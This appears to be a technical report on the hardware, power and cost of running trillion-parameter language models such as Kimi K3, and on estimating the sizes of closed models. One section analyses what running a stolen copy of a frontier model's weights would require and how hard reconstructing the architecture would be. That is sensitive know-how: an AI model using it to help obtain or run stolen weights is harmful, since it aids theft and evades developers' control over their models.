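Unsloth reports 36 tokens per second for its 594-gigabyte "1-bit" build of K3 on four B200s. One user ran the 861-gigabyte build on a rented server with eight of them. B200s usually come in servers of eight, so a buyer who needs only four may still have to pay for a full server. ServeTheHome, a site that reviews server hardware, mentions servers with eight RTX Pro 6000 workstation cards as another option. Each card has 96 gigabytes of memory, for a total of 768, which is enough for the 594-gigabyte build but not the 861-gigabyte one.

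The DGX Station is a desktop computer with one large accelerator. It has about 750 gigabytes of memory, with roughly 250 in fast accelerator memory and 500 in ordinary memory that runs at about 0.4 terabytes per second. Unsloth's guide lists it among the machines that can run K3 but doesn't give a speed. If the fast memory holds the weights that every token uses and about a quarter of the experts, each token takes about 16 milliseconds of reading from each kind of memory, for an estimated maximum of some 30 tokens per second. Real machines fall well short of such maximums, so 10 to 20 is more likely.

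### Sixteen DGX Sparks

The DGX Spark is a small desktop computer from Nvidia with 128 gigabytes of memory, and several other manufacturers sell versions of it. Each machine reads its memory at 273 gigabytes per second, about a thirtieth of a B300's rate. Sixteen can hold the full K3. In the Nvidia developer forum thread *Full Kimi K3 running on 16x GB10 cluster*, the user ciprianveg describes doing this at home by joining an eight-machine cluster to a brother's.

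The first reported speed, over 21 tokens per second, turned out to be inflated. The model was repeating itself, and repeated text is easy for the draft model in speculative decoding to guess. Once ciprianveg had fixed the loop, the cluster wrote about 15 tokens per second at the start of a coding session and 8 to 9 after 64,000 tokens of text. The owner concluded that it was too slow for agentic coding. Later software brought these results:

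| Text already in memory | Tokens read per second | Tokens written per second |
|---|---|---|
| almost none | 611 | 21 |
| 60,000 tokens | 684 | 13 |
| 120,000 tokens | 650 | 11 |

After that update, ciprianveg wrote that the cluster was starting to be usable for coding. It scored 91 out of 100 for the quality of its tool calls but only 11 for responsiveness, with a median turn of 12 seconds. Another participant argued that speed matters less than context length and quality because K3 can work unsupervised for hours. That is a fair argument for overnight jobs, but not for someone waiting at the keyboard.

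Connecting more Sparks doesn't multiply the speed. ServeTheHome's *BIG AI Cluster Little Power the 8x NVIDIA GB10 Cluster* advises running a model on as few machines as will hold it. Nvidia officially supports clusters of up to four.

The usual price given for sixteen, about $100,000 including the network, is one buyer's estimate, posted on Moonshot AI's repository. ServeTheHome put its own cluster of eight at $23,000 to $35,000 and reported that the price had risen by about $9,000 since they built it, because memory had become more expensive. Sixteen at the upper end of that range would cost $70,000, so $100,000 is plausible if prices kept rising.

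A single Spark can also run K3 by reading the experts from its disk. OakMind AI's *Kimi K3 NVFP4* reports 0.16 tokens per second after a wait of six and a half minutes for the first token. The longest test, 256 tokens, took about 33 minutes including the wait and ended before the model had finished reasoning.

### Linked Mac Studios

Apple's Mac Studio with the M3 Ultra chip came with up to 512 gigabytes of memory. It reads that memory three times as fast as a Spark but does arithmetic only about a quarter as fast, according to figures Willison quotes. Macs are therefore better at generating text, and Sparks are better at processing prompts. The developers of Exo, a program that links such machines, combined the two by processing the prompt on a Spark and sending the cache to a Mac.

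MindStudio describes four of these Macs running an 817-gigabyte build of K3 at 14.7 tokens per second. They process prompts at 238 tokens per second, so a 142,000-token prompt would take ten minutes, compared with under four on the sixteen Sparks. The cluster took about four hours to build one web application.

A one-trillion-parameter model suits these machines better. AppleInsider reports tests in which Kimi K2 Thinking ran at 21.6 tokens per second on two Mac Studios and 28.3 on four. These speeds depend on direct memory links over the Thunderbolt cables. In Creative Strategies' *Running a 1T parameter model on a $40K Mac Studio Cluster*, Kimi K2 ran at 25 tokens per second with the links and 5 without.

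Apple no longer sells the 512-gigabyte version. One of ServeTheHome's readers blames memory prices, saying that the memory alone would now cost nearly $15,000.

### A server with processors only

A server with 1.5 to 2 terabytes of ordinary memory is the simplest machine that holds the full K3, and one with a terabyte holds the 861-gigabyte build. Their speed is uncertain because people have published predictions for such servers but hardly any measurements. In another discussion on Moonshot AI's repository, a user predicts about 5 tokens per second from four server processors with a total of 32 memory channels. Their bandwidth would allow about 11, so 5 is possible if the software distributes memory reads well. The same user estimates a price of at least $10,000, which looks far too low. If 512 gigabytes of memory cost $15,000, the 1.5 terabytes for K3 would cost about $45,000, excluding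 processors.

At that price, a processor-only server isn't much of a bargain. Sixteen Sparks cost about twice as much, but they generate text several times faster and have an even larger speed advantage when processing prompts. The server's advantages are that, as a single machine, it needs no cluster network, and that its owner can later add an accelerator for the weights that every token uses.

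### The power bill for an eight-GPU server

A server with eight B300s draws over 3 kilowatts at idle. In ServeTheHome's *ASUS XA NB3I-E12 Review A Massive 8x NVIDIA B300 GPU Server*, the reviewers observed more than 10 kilowatts under load and expected some configurations could exceed 12. Five of the server's ten 3.2-kilowatt power supplies are backups, so their combined 32 kilowatts overstates how much power it can draw.

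Each accelerator idles at around 180 watts, and Nvidia rates it at 1.1 kilowatts under full load, so the eight chips account for 8.8 of the 12 kilowatts. The remaining 3.2 go to the two ordinary processors, memory, network cards, disks and fans. A decent air conditioner uses about 1 kilowatt to remove 3 kilowatts of heat, so cooling adds another third to the power use. The costs below assume electricity at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour.

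| | Idle | Load ServeTheHome observed | Near the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | 1.4 kW | – | 8.8 kW |
| Rest of the server | 1.6 kW | – | 3.2 kW |
| Cooling | 1 kW | 3.3 kW | 4 kW |
| Total | 4 kW | 13.3 kW | 16 kW |
| Energy per day | 96 kWh | 320 kWh | 384 kWh |
| Energy per year | 35,000 kWh | 117,000 kWh | 140,000 kWh |
| Electricity per year | $5,300 | $17,500 | $21,000 |

At full load all year, the server and its cooling use as much electricity as about thirteen average American homes. That electricity costs $21,000, only about 4 percent of the likely purchase price, so it is a minor expense for anyone who can afford the server. Supplying 16 kilowatts to a room and removing the heat is harder than paying for the electricity. A home charger for an electric car may draw 7 to 11 kilowatts, but only for a few hours a night.

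Sixteen Sparks draw far less power than an eight-GPU server and can run on household wiring, but they use more energy per token. At 2 kilowatts and 15 to 21 tokens per second, the Sparks use roughly 95 to 135 joules per token. The server, at its full 12 kilowatts and 331 tokens per second with speculative decoding, uses 36 joules per token.

### What a circuit or a server room can supply

American electricians normally limit continuous loads to 80 percent of a circuit's rating, so a common 15-amp, 120-volt circuit can supply 1.44 kilowatts continuously.

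| Supply | Continuous power | What it can run |
|---|---|---|
| One 15-amp circuit, 120 volts | 1.4 kW | 8 Sparks or 4 Mac Studios |
| One 20-amp circuit, 120 volts | 1.9 kW | a DGX Station |
| Two 15-amp circuits, 120 volts | 2.9 kW | 16 Sparks |
| One 50-amp circuit, 240 volts | 9.6 kW | an eight-GPU server only if the owner limits its power |
| One 60-amp three-phase circuit, 208 volts | 17 kW | one eight-GPU server, with its cooling |
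| A server room with 50 kW | 50 kW | three eight-GPU servers, with their cooling |

Measurements give the Spark figures some support. ServeTheHome measured 900 to 950 watts for eight Sparks and their network switches running Kimi K2.5, and the draw could reach 1.2 kilowatts if the processors work harder. Two such clusters would draw about 1.9 kilowatts, which agrees with the forum's figure of just over 2 for sixteen Sparks. Prompts may raise the draw. In *Best $17 you can spend for a GB10 machine*, the owner of a Spark-type computer measured up to 180 watts at the wall while it read a prompt. At that rate, sixteen would draw 2.9 kilowatts, exactly what two circuits supply. Limiting the chip's clock speed cut the draw to 125 watts, so an owner can give up some speed for a safe margin. The power supply can deliver 240 watts, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia DGX Spark review*, but part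 of that is for the network card and attached devices.

A full rack of eight-GPU servers draws too much power for a small server room. ServeTheHome calculates that four of these servers draw 48 to 50 kilowatts and five draw 60, not counting cooling.

### Heat, noise and storage

The server's 12 kilowatts of heat would warm the air in a 50-cubic-meter room by about 12 °C in the first minute if the walls and furniture absorbed none of it. They do absorb some, but if the room had no cooling or the cooling failed, the server would still have to slow down or switch off within minutes. Removing that much heat takes three or four large window air conditioners, or a unit made for server rooms. Sixteen Sparks give off slightly more heat than a portable heater, and ordinary office air conditioning can handle that.

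An eight-GPU server is too loud to keep near a desk because rows of fast fans push air through it. It is also so heavy that lifting it into a rack takes four people, according to ServeTheHome's editor. The Sparks are quiet. In ServeTheHome's cluster, the network switch made the most noise, and it was hard to hear from 5 to 10 meters away. A faster switch would suit sixteen machines better, but ciprianveg decided against one because it was too loud for a home.

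The weights also need disk space, often for several copies. Hyperstack stored a complete copy on each of its four servers, a total of 6.24 terabytes, because every accelerator loads its share from the local disk. Sixteen Sparks with a full copy each would need 25 terabytes, though they could share one fast network disk instead. Hyperstack's servers downloaded their copies in about 32 minutes. Downloading one copy would take three and a half hours over an office connection of 1 gigabit per second, or a day and a half over a 100-megabit home connection.

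Restarting takes time too. Hyperstack's servers needed more than five minutes to load the weights and eleven minutes to start answering. On the Sparks, ciprianveg needed over an hour to make each change and retest.

### The smallest configuration for each minimum

Kimi K2.5, a one-trillion-parameter model, takes up about 591 gigabytes in Nvidia's 4-bit version, according to *Nvidia releases Kimi K2.5 NVFP4! (1T, 591GB)*. Five Sparks have enough memory to hold it, but the usual way of splitting each layer across machines requires eight. A 2-bit build takes up about 375 gigabytes, according to *Kimi K2.5 viable on a DGX cluster?*. The fastest case is a service on eight B200s, described in Baseten's *Kimi K2 Thinking at 140+ TPS on NVIDIA Blackwell*. K3 is the example of a three-trillion-parameter model below.

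| Minimum | One trillion parameters | Three trillion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| The weights fit, heavily compressed | one 512 GB Mac Studio | a 512 GB Mac Studio linked to a 128 GB machine |
| The weights fit at about 4 bits | a server with 1 TB of ordinary memory | a server with 2 TB of ordinary memory |
| It produces text | a 96 GB laptop, reading from disk | a 64 GB laptop, reading from disk |
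| It is fast enough for chat | two 512 GB Mac Studios | four 512 GB Mac Studios, or 16 Sparks for the full weights |
| It is fast enough for long coding sessions | one server with eight B200s | one server with eight B300s or MI355Xs |
| Someone can keep it going | eight Sparks and a spare | 16 Sparks and one or two spares |

The last row is a judgment, since nobody has published a test of K3 running for months on such equipment. The Mac Studios would be smaller, but if one fails, its owner can't buy a new 512-gigabyte replacement. Sparks are sold at retail, one person can carry and swap them, and ServeTheHome uses its cluster of eight every day.

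## The size of closed models and what a stolen copy would need

Anyone can work out Kimi K3's hardware needs because Moonshot AI published the model's files. The companies behind the strongest closed models rarely publish even a parameter count. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, GPT-4 was the first model for which OpenAI kept the number secret. The hardware needed to run a stolen copy would depend on its total parameters, its active parameters and the number of bits per weight. Outsiders have to estimate all three. Estimates of the total for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 range from 1.5 to 9.7 trillion parameters. At the low end, a copy would fit on one eight-accelerator server, while at the high end it would need several.

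### Price and speed

Larger models cost more to run and are slower on the same hardware, so the price and speed of a public service are clues to the model's size. Erdil (2024), in *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, used both to estimate the size of GPT-4o. OpenAI charged $10 per million output tokens for GPT-4o and delivered 100 to 150 tokens per second to each user. The older GPT-4 Turbo cost $30 per million and reached at most about 55 tokens per second. Erdil assumed the original GPT-4 had 1.8 trillion parameters and calculated how fast and how cheaply Nvidia H200s could serve smaller versions of it. A version about an eighth of the size best matched GPT-4o's price and speed, giving an estimate of around 200 billion parameters. Erdil warned that this could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

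The main weakness of estimating a model's size from its speed and price is that outsiders don't know the profit margin. Erdil put Claude 3.5 Sonnet at around 400 billion parameters, based on 60 tokens per second and $15 per million output tokens. But Erdil also thought that a very well optimized service might have run the full-size GPT-4 at that speed and price without losing money. The lower figure of 400 billion depends largely on the assumption that Anthropic was making a good profit. A company that spends $2 of every $10 it earns on running a model could double that cost without raising the price and still keep $6.

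Speed depends on software as well as size. Speculative decoding tripled K3's speed on the same eight accelerators, and an outsider who saw only the speed might have concluded that Moonshot had switched to a model a third as large. Similarly, Anthropic's Opus 4.5 was faster than Opus 4.1 and its price was two thirds lower. Anthropic may have made the model smaller or moved a model of the same size to better hardware.

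Thompson (2026), who maintains a table of more than 800 language models, points out that price also mainly reflects a model's active parameters. Memory depends on total parameters, and the ratio of total to active parameters varies a lot between models. The ratio is 27 for K3, and it might be 8 or 30 for a closed model.

### The memory of the machines a model was built for

Developers try to size a model to fit comfortably on the hardware they will have. A common rule of thumb is to use half the memory of a group of linked accelerators for the weights and leave the other half for users' text. Nvidia's rack of 72 GB300s has 20.7 terabytes of memory, so by this rule it would hold a model of about 10 trillion parameters at 8 bits each. Amazon's Trainium 2 Ultra, a group of 64 linked chips, has 6 terabytes, enough for 3 trillion. Outside analysts have used this reasoning to guess that Anthropic's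 recent Opus models have 3 trillion parameters and its larger Mythos 5 has 10 trillion.

K3's known size of 2.8 trillion parameters allows a test of the rule. Half the memory of eight B300s holds 2.2 trillion parameters in K3's 4.25-bit format, which is not far below the actual size. But applying the rule to the 64 accelerators Moonshot recommends would have given 17 trillion. The method works only if the analyst knows which machine the developer planned for and how many bits the model uses per weight. A developer can also accept a model that fits its servers poorly, as DeepSeek did when it spread its 671-billion-parameter V3 over many eight-accelerator servers.

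Remarks about future chips are weaker evidence of the same kind. *GPT 6*, a page that collects news about OpenAI's models, quotes an August 2026 statement by SemiAnalysis that OpenAI's own chip would be valuable for "future 10–20 trillion parameter models". The word "future" suggests that OpenAI's models were smaller at the time, but the remark doesn't disclose their size.

### What the programming interface gives away

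Developers use a closed model through a programming interface, and the replies contain some information about the model's shape. K3, for example, calculates its roughly 160,000 scores for the next token from one row of 7,168 numbers. The sets of scores can therefore vary in only 7,168 independent ways, and an outsider who collects enough of them can use statistical analysis to find the length of the row, which is the model's width. Two research groups demonstrated this in 2024, and the main providers then removed or restricted the features that made it practical.

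Ellis, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access*, showed that restricted interfaces still leak some information about a model's architecture. Their method, NightVision, needs only the response time and the probability of each token that the model returns. It estimates the model's width from the probabilities and the number of layers from how the delay before the first token grows with prompt length. It then calculates the parameter count from those two estimates. On 32 open models, the width was wrong by 23 percent on average. For models above 3 billion parameters, the layer and parameter counts were wrong by about 53 percent.

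An error of 53 percent would be acceptable here, but the largest model in the test had 30 billion parameters. Ellis and colleagues also didn't test the timing step on mixture-of-experts models as companies deploy them. Their default formula assumes an ordinary feed-forward step in each layer. With K3's true width and 93 layers, it gives only about 64 billion parameters, 43 times too few, because it leaves out the 896 experts. The method is also expensive, since the median attempt used about 400 billion tokens, which would cost $2 million at $5 per million.

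The timing step is also a problem for recent models because it assumes that every layer compares each token with all the earlier ones, which makes the work grow with the square of the prompt's length. Only 24 of K3's 93 layers do this, and the method would probably miss most of the others. In September 2026 the research group Epoch AI measured how response times grow with prompt length in closed models. Anthropic's Sonnet and Opus showed much less of this square-law growth than OpenAI's GPT models. These measurements give some information about how each company designs attention, but very little about model size.

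### Statements by executives

Elon Musk has been unusually open about the size of the Grok models. In November 2025 he said that Grok 3 and Grok 4 were based on a model with 3 trillion parameters and that Grok 5 would have 6 trillion. According to 凤凰网's *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026), he added in April 2026 that the Colossus II data center was training seven models at once, including one with 6 trillion parameters and one with 10 trillion. He didn't say which would become Grok 5, and the company still hadn't released it in early December.

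A statement from the head of the company is the best evidence available of any closed model's size, but it omits the active parameter count and the number format, and plans for an unreleased model can change. Newer versions aren't always larger. Musk has said that Grok 4.20 has 500 billion parameters, a sixth as many as Grok 4.

The Grok figures can also be used to check other estimates. Thompson estimated 3 trillion parameters for both Grok 3 and Grok 4 months before Musk confirmed it, by combining prices, test scores, the developer's computing capacity and private information from several labs. Both models share one base, so this counts as only one correct estimate. For an estimate of 2 trillion, Thompson gives an error range of 1 to 3 trillion, or up to 4 trillion on a more cautious view.

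### Recall of obscure facts

The most discussed estimates come from quizzing the models on obscure facts. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) uses facts that a model has to store because it can't work them out by reasoning, such as the founding year of a small town. Earlier research suggests that a parameter can store only about 2 to 4 bits of factual knowledge, so the number of obscure facts a model knows should indicate its total parameter count. Li confirmed that knowledge in mixture-of-experts models follows total parameters more closely than active parameters, which makes this method better suited than price to estimating memory.

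The test has 1,400 questions in seven tiers of difficulty. The easiest tier includes a question about the capital of Norway, and a harder tier includes one about when the town of Eliot, Maine, was founded. Li sorted the questions using six models of increasing size. A question belongs to the fourth tier, for example, if the fourth model answers it correctly and the third doesn't. The seventh tier contains questions that none of the six models answered correctly.

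Li then gave the test to open models of known size, 89 of them in the first version, and fitted a straight line:

accuracy = a × log₁₀(parameters) + b

Reading the line backwards gives an estimate of a closed model's size from its accuracy. Because the size scale is logarithmic, small differences in accuracy correspond to large differences in estimated size. In the current version, a tenfold increase in parameters adds about 16 points of accuracy, so a one-point difference in accuracy changes the size estimate by 16 percent.

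The first version appeared in April 2026 and estimated GPT-5.5 at about 9.7 trillion parameters, with a 90 percent range of 3.2 to 28.7 trillion. The figure spread quickly. Two other researchers then reran Li's code and found two serious problems.

The first was in the scoring, which gave one point for a correct answer, nothing for a refusal and minus one for a wrong answer. A small model that guessed at every question in a hard tier and got 5 percent right should have scored 0.05 − 0.95 = −0.90 for that tier. The paper stated that negative scores counted in full, but the code raised them to zero. This helped small models most, because they guess more and refuse less. Raising their scores made the fitted line too flat, so high scores produced enormous size estimates. In one version of the calculation, removing this floor alone cut the estimate for GPT-5.5 from 8.8 to 1.9 trillion parameters.

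The reanalysis also flagged 131 of the questions as ambiguous or wrong, mostly because several researchers or places had the same name. After both corrections, the estimate for GPT-5.5 was about 1.5 trillion parameters, with a range of 0.26 to 8.3 trillion.

| Model | True size | First version | After both corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 1.04 trillion | 3.1 trillion | 0.68 trillion |
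| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.67 trillion | 0.59 trillion | 0.56 trillion |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.67 trillion | 0.42 trillion | 0.76 trillion |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | unknown | 4.0 trillion | 1.1 trillion |
| GPT-5.5 | unknown | 9.7 trillion | 1.5 trillion |

The corrected method isn't clearly more accurate. It does better on K2.5, but K2.5 was one of the six models used to sort the questions, which inflates its score. Across all the open models, the corrected line fits worse than the original, and its range is nearly twice as wide in each direction. The reanalysis presents the sixfold drop as evidence that the method is fragile, though it still describes the basic idea as sound. It doesn't present 1.5 trillion as the true size of GPT-5.5.

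Li accepted the criticism and published a revised version in July. It drops the penalty for wrong answers, so the floor no longer matters, and leaves out 89 ambiguous questions. The new estimate for GPT-5.5 is about 4.7 trillion parameters, with a range of 1.5 to 15.1 trillion.

In the more careful revision, Li recalculated the results with five different penalties for wrong answers. The line fitted the open models about equally well each time, but the estimate for Claude Opus 4.7 rose from 0.54 to 1.5 trillion parameters and the one for GPT-4.1 fell from 2.2 to 1.3 trillion. The dispute is hard to settle because there is no way to choose the right penalty from the fit to the open models. A harsher penalty favors models that decline to answer when uncertain over models that guess, and companies train their models differently in this respect.

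Refusals cause the most obvious errors, because the test counts each one as if the model didn't know the answer. Without a penalty, the revised method gives 1.3 trillion parameters for Opus 4.6, 0.54 trillion for Opus 4.7 and 0.24 trillion for Opus 4.8. Anthropic almost certainly didn't shrink the model by four fifths in two releases, but the later versions decline to answer far more often. Li treats the estimates for models that refuse often as lower bounds.

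The line is also based on very little data above a trillion parameters. The open models used to fit it include only two sizes in that range, the Kimi K2 series at about 1 trillion and DeepSeek V4-Pro at 1.6 trillion. Adding K3, at 2.8 trillion, would clearly improve it. Training methods also affect the estimates. The revised line puts Nvidia's Nemotron-70B at 490 billion parameters, seven times its real size.

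The revised method's errors on the Grok models are modest, which is somewhat reassuring. It estimates 2.1 trillion parameters for Grok 3 and 2.0 trillion for Grok 4, compared with Musk's figure of 3 trillion, and 0.69 trillion for Grok 4.20, compared with 0.5 trillion. The method can probably distinguish a model of half a trillion parameters from one of 5 trillion, but not one of 3 trillion from one of 8 trillion.

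Agreement between estimators can also mislead. In June, Thompson noted that an independent estimate of about 5 trillion parameters for Claude Opus 4.6 matched Li's 5.3 trillion, and counted such matches as grounds for confidence. A month later, the revised method gave 1.6 trillion.

### Estimates for the models of late 2026

Size estimates are weakest for the newest models. 凤凰网's *OpenAI曝光GPT-6！传10万亿参数，8月强行发布* (2026) repeats a rumor that GPT-6 Astra has about 10 trillion parameters. The article qualifies the figure with "if". It also seems less reliable because it describes OpenAI's previous base model as having about 4 trillion "tokens", presumably meaning parameters.

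| Model | Estimated total parameters | Evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 3 trillion | Musk's statement | strong |
| Grok 5 (unreleased in early December) | 6 or 10 trillion | Musk's statements about models in training | fairly strong for the sizes, weak for which one it will be |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.7 trillion (1.5 to 15.1) | factual recall | weak |
| Claude Fable 5 | 3.5 trillion (1.1 to 11.2) | factual recall | weak, and too low if the model refuses often |
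| Claude Mythos 5 | about 10 trillion | memory of the likely hardware | weak |
| GPT-6 Astra | about 10 trillion | rumor | very weak |

Most of these figures lie between 3 and 10 trillion parameters. A total of 1.5 trillion is a reasonable low case because it is both the corrected estimate for GPT-5.5 and the bottom of Li's revised range. Five trillion is a reasonable middle case, and 10 trillion is a reasonable high case, though not an upper limit.

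### From parameters to servers

The memory formula and the size of a B300 accelerator are enough for a rough conversion. For the middle case in K3's 4.25-bit format:

5 trillion × 4.25 ÷ 8 = 2.66 terabytes

A B300 accelerator has 288 gigabytes of memory. If nine tenths of that, or 259 gigabytes, is used for weights, the model's 2,660 gigabytes of weights need 11 accelerators (2,660 ÷ 259 = 10.3), which in practice means two servers. The power figures below allow 16 kilowatts per server, including cooling.

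| Total parameters | Bits per weight | Weights | B300s needed | Servers | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 trillion | 4.25 | 0.8 TB | 4 | 1 | 16 kW |
| 1.5 trillion | 8 | 1.5 TB | 6 | 1 | 16 kW |
| 5 trillion | 4.25 | 2.7 TB | 11 | 2 | 32 kW |
| 5 trillion | 8 | 5 TB | 20 | 3 | 48 kW |
| 10 trillion | 4.25 | 5.3 TB | 21 | 3 | 48 kW |
| 10 trillion | 8 | 10 TB | 39 | 5 | 80 kW |

A server room with 50 kilowatts of power could run the servers needed in every case except the last. At half a million dollars or more per server, the hardware would cost from $0.5 million to over $2.5 million. If GPT-5.5 had 15 trillion parameters, the top of Li's range, it would need four servers at 4.25 bits per parameter or eight at 8 bits. Either would be too many for a 50-kilowatt room.

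These counts assume that the developer keeps nearly all the weights in one format. K3's exempted parts made it about 5 percent larger than the 4.25-bit figure, and a closed model could have more of them. Files saved at 16 bits would take twice the space of the 8-bit version until someone converted them. Compressed further, to 2.5 bits per weight, a 5-trillion-parameter model would take up 1.56 terabytes, the same as K3, and would fit on a single server. This compression would reduce the model's ability more if the developer had already trained it to work with 4-bit weights.

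Speed is harder to predict because it depends on the number of active parameters. The largest case in the table is a 10-trillion-parameter model at 8 bits on five servers, each holding a block of layers. If 4 percent of the parameters are active, as in K3, the servers read 400 gigabytes per token, which takes about 6 milliseconds. If 12.5 percent are active, reading takes about 20 milliseconds. With another 7 milliseconds for fixed delays like K3's, one user would get roughly 75 tokens per second in the first case and 38 in the second. Both are fast enough for serious work if the software is nearly as good as what K3's users have.

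Desktop machines become less practical as models grow. Based on memory alone, the low case at 4.25 bits needs 7 DGX Sparks, the middle case 24 and the high case 47. The sixteen-machine cluster that runs K3 took its owner a lot of work and would be even slower with a larger model.

### What the weights are worth without the code

All of this assumes that whoever holds the weights can run them. The weights are only tables of numbers, and each table has a name and dimensions. Someone who has them without the program that runs the model would have to work out which operations the program performs and in what order.

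Someone who had only K3's tables could tell from their dimensions that the model works with rows of 7,168 numbers and that most layers have 896 experts. They couldn't tell that the router selects 16 of those experts for each token, because that number is in a small configuration file. The tables also don't contain the rule by which KDA fades old information. The tokenizer is another separate file, and without it nobody knows which piece of text each of the 160,000 vocabulary entries stands for.

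Some missing details would be easy to test. If everything else is right, a model predicts ordinary text worse with the wrong number of experts than with the correct number. Testing is harder when several details are missing. If three operations are wrong, the model may still produce nonsense after one is fixed, so the person testing it can't tell that the fix was correct.

Small mistakes, such as the wrong constant in the conversion of Kimi K2.6, can go unnoticed because the model still works. People who have the original model can find such mistakes by comparing outputs, but someone reconstructing an unreleased model has nothing to compare with and might end up with an inferior version without realizing it.

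Guesses about how long a reconstruction would take range from many months of one person's work to millions of person-years, depending on how unusual the design is. Those who expect it to be slow point out that outside developers needed considerable effort to get Google's open model Gemma working properly, even though they had a paper describing the design and a program that almost worked. The upper end of the range still seems far too high for a model that resembles published ones, because closed and open models share many basic components and AI systems can now do much of the programming. A design with several unpublished inventions could take much longer.

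A thief may never have to work out the architecture from the weights alone. Every machine that serves the model needs the weights, the tokenizer, the configuration and the program, so whoever obtains the weights is likely to get at least part of the code too. The code is also tiny compared with the weights, which take up terabytes. Someone who has the original program can work out the architecture mostly by reading it. A thief is more likely to get weights without code if the weights come from a storage system that holds nothing else, or if the developer guards the two separately.

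Even the complete code might not run on the hardware available, because a company's serving software may depend on its own internal systems and on a particular type of chip. Weights prepared for Amazon's or Google's chips may be arranged differently from those for Nvidia's, or use another low-bit format. Weights can be rearranged without loss, but converting them between low-bit formats can lose information, as it did with DeepSeek's V4-Flash. The most heavily optimized parts of the serving software would also need rewriting for a different type of chip.

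This obstacle is probably smaller than it was, because the leading companies use several kinds of chips. 凤凰网 reports that SpaceX's filing with the US securities regulator describes an agreement to supply Anthropic with computing capacity from about 325,000 Nvidia GPUs. Anthropic therefore presumably has software that runs its models on Nvidia hardware, which is the easiest to buy or rent.

A simple program could produce correct but slow output. LMSYS's software improvements more than doubled K3's single-user speed, but LMSYS had a published design and an existing serving program to build on. A group with the weights and a description of the architecture might therefore have a working model within weeks but need much longer to make it fast. Until then, the group would need more hardware than the table shows to do the same amount of work.

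## How the minimum for a given ability changes over time

The memory needed for a given level of ability falls over time because smaller models keep catching up with older large ones. The strongest models keep getting larger, though, so running the newest one takes more and more memory. The figures for Kimi K3 describe this rising minimum, but the falling one matters more for a particular dangerous ability.

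### The largest open models since 2024

The release dates in the table come from *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026). The sizes of the first three models are calculated from their parameter counts and bits per parameter. The server in each row has eight of the best Nvidia accelerators that customers could readily buy at the time.

| Release | Model | Parameters | Bits per parameter | Weights | Server | Server memory |
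|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | 0.4 trillion | 16 | 810 GB | 8 H100s | 640 GB |
| December 2024 | DeepSeek V3 | 0.67 trillion | 8 | 671 GB | 8 H200s | 1,128 GB |
| July 2025 | Kimi K2 | 1 trillion | 8 | 1,000 GB | 8 B200s | 1,440 GB |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | mostly 4 | 1,560 GB | 8 B300s | 2,304 GB |

In two years the parameter count grew sevenfold, but the weights only doubled in size because developers moved from 16 bits per parameter to 4. Memory in the newest servers grew 3.6-fold. In 2024, Llama needed two of the newest servers, or one for the 8-bit version that Meta also published. K3 needs one of today's newest servers, or four 2024 servers with H100s.

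K3 is also easier to run fast than Llama 3.1 405B. Llama has no experts, so the hardware has to read all 810 gigabytes for every token, about six times K3's 137 gigabytes.

Developers can't repeat the memory saving they got by cutting parameters from 16 bits to 4, because models lose ability at much lower precision. Any further growth in parameter count will therefore increase memory needs proportionally. From Llama to K3, the count grew by a factor of 2.6 a year. At that rate, the largest open model of mid-2027 would have about 7.4 trillion parameters and take 3.9 terabytes at K3's precision, which would require two B300 servers. However, four models are too few to establish a reliable trend, and Moonshot kept K3.1 Pro the same size as K3.

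### What a gaming GPU can run

In June 2023, GPT-4 was the strongest model available. Epoch AI lists it with an estimated 1.8 trillion parameters and a score of 31 percent on a test of graduate-level science questions. A year later, Google released Gemma 2, whose 27-billion-parameter version scored 36 percent and also ranked slightly higher in users' votes. GPT-4 would have needed 1.8 terabytes for its weights at 8 bits, while this version of Gemma 2 needs about 15 gigabytes at 4 bits.

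In August 2025, Epoch AI studied how long open models that fit on one top gaming GPU usually take to catch up with the best models. The most recent such GPU, Nvidia's RTX 5090, cost under $2,500 and has 32 gigabytes of memory. Epoch AI reserved about 7 gigabytes for the cache of an 8,000-token text and 2 for overhead, leaving 23, enough for roughly 40 billion parameters at a little over 4 bits each. It then fitted one line to the best scores of models within this size limit and another to the best scores of any model, and measured the average time between the lines.

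| Measure | What it tests | Average lag |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | a combination of several tests | 6.3 months |
| MMLU-Pro | difficult multiple-choice questions in many subjects | 7.3 months |
| GPQA-Diamond | graduate-level science | 7.4 months |
| LMArena | users' votes between two models' answers | 12.4 months |

The first three results are not fully independent, because the index includes the other two tests. Epoch AI warns that developers of small models are more likely to tune them for particular benchmarks, so the lag in ordinary use may be longer. The LMArena result is consistent with this warning, since users there ask their own questions.

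The analysis *How far behind are open models?* covers open models of all sizes and puts their lag at four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions developers can't see.

The size limit is also on the high side, because a reasoning model may write 20,000 tokens before it answers. The cache then takes about 16 gigabytes, which leaves room for only about 25 billion parameters.

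Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists no later edition of the gaming-GPU study. Kim's 3-bit version of Qwen3.8-27B gives a rough idea of what a gaming GPU can do in late 2026. Its weights take up 10 gigabytes, which leaves plenty of room for the cache. It does about as well as K3 on competition mathematics but solves only 42 percent of DeepSWE's long programming tasks, compared with K3's 67.5 percent, though the two figures may come from different agent software. A gaming GPU can match a recent frontier model on short, well-defined problems well before it can match one on long tasks.

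### How far open models trail closed ones

Outsiders can usually run a closed model's ability on their own hardware once an open-weight model matches it. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured this delay on a single scale of test scores. For each open model, the delay runs from the day a publicly available closed model first reached the same score to the day the open model's weights were released.

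| Open model | Weights released | Lag at release |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 71 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 130 days |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | November 2026 | 64 days |
| Amazon Ergo | December 2026 | 175 days |

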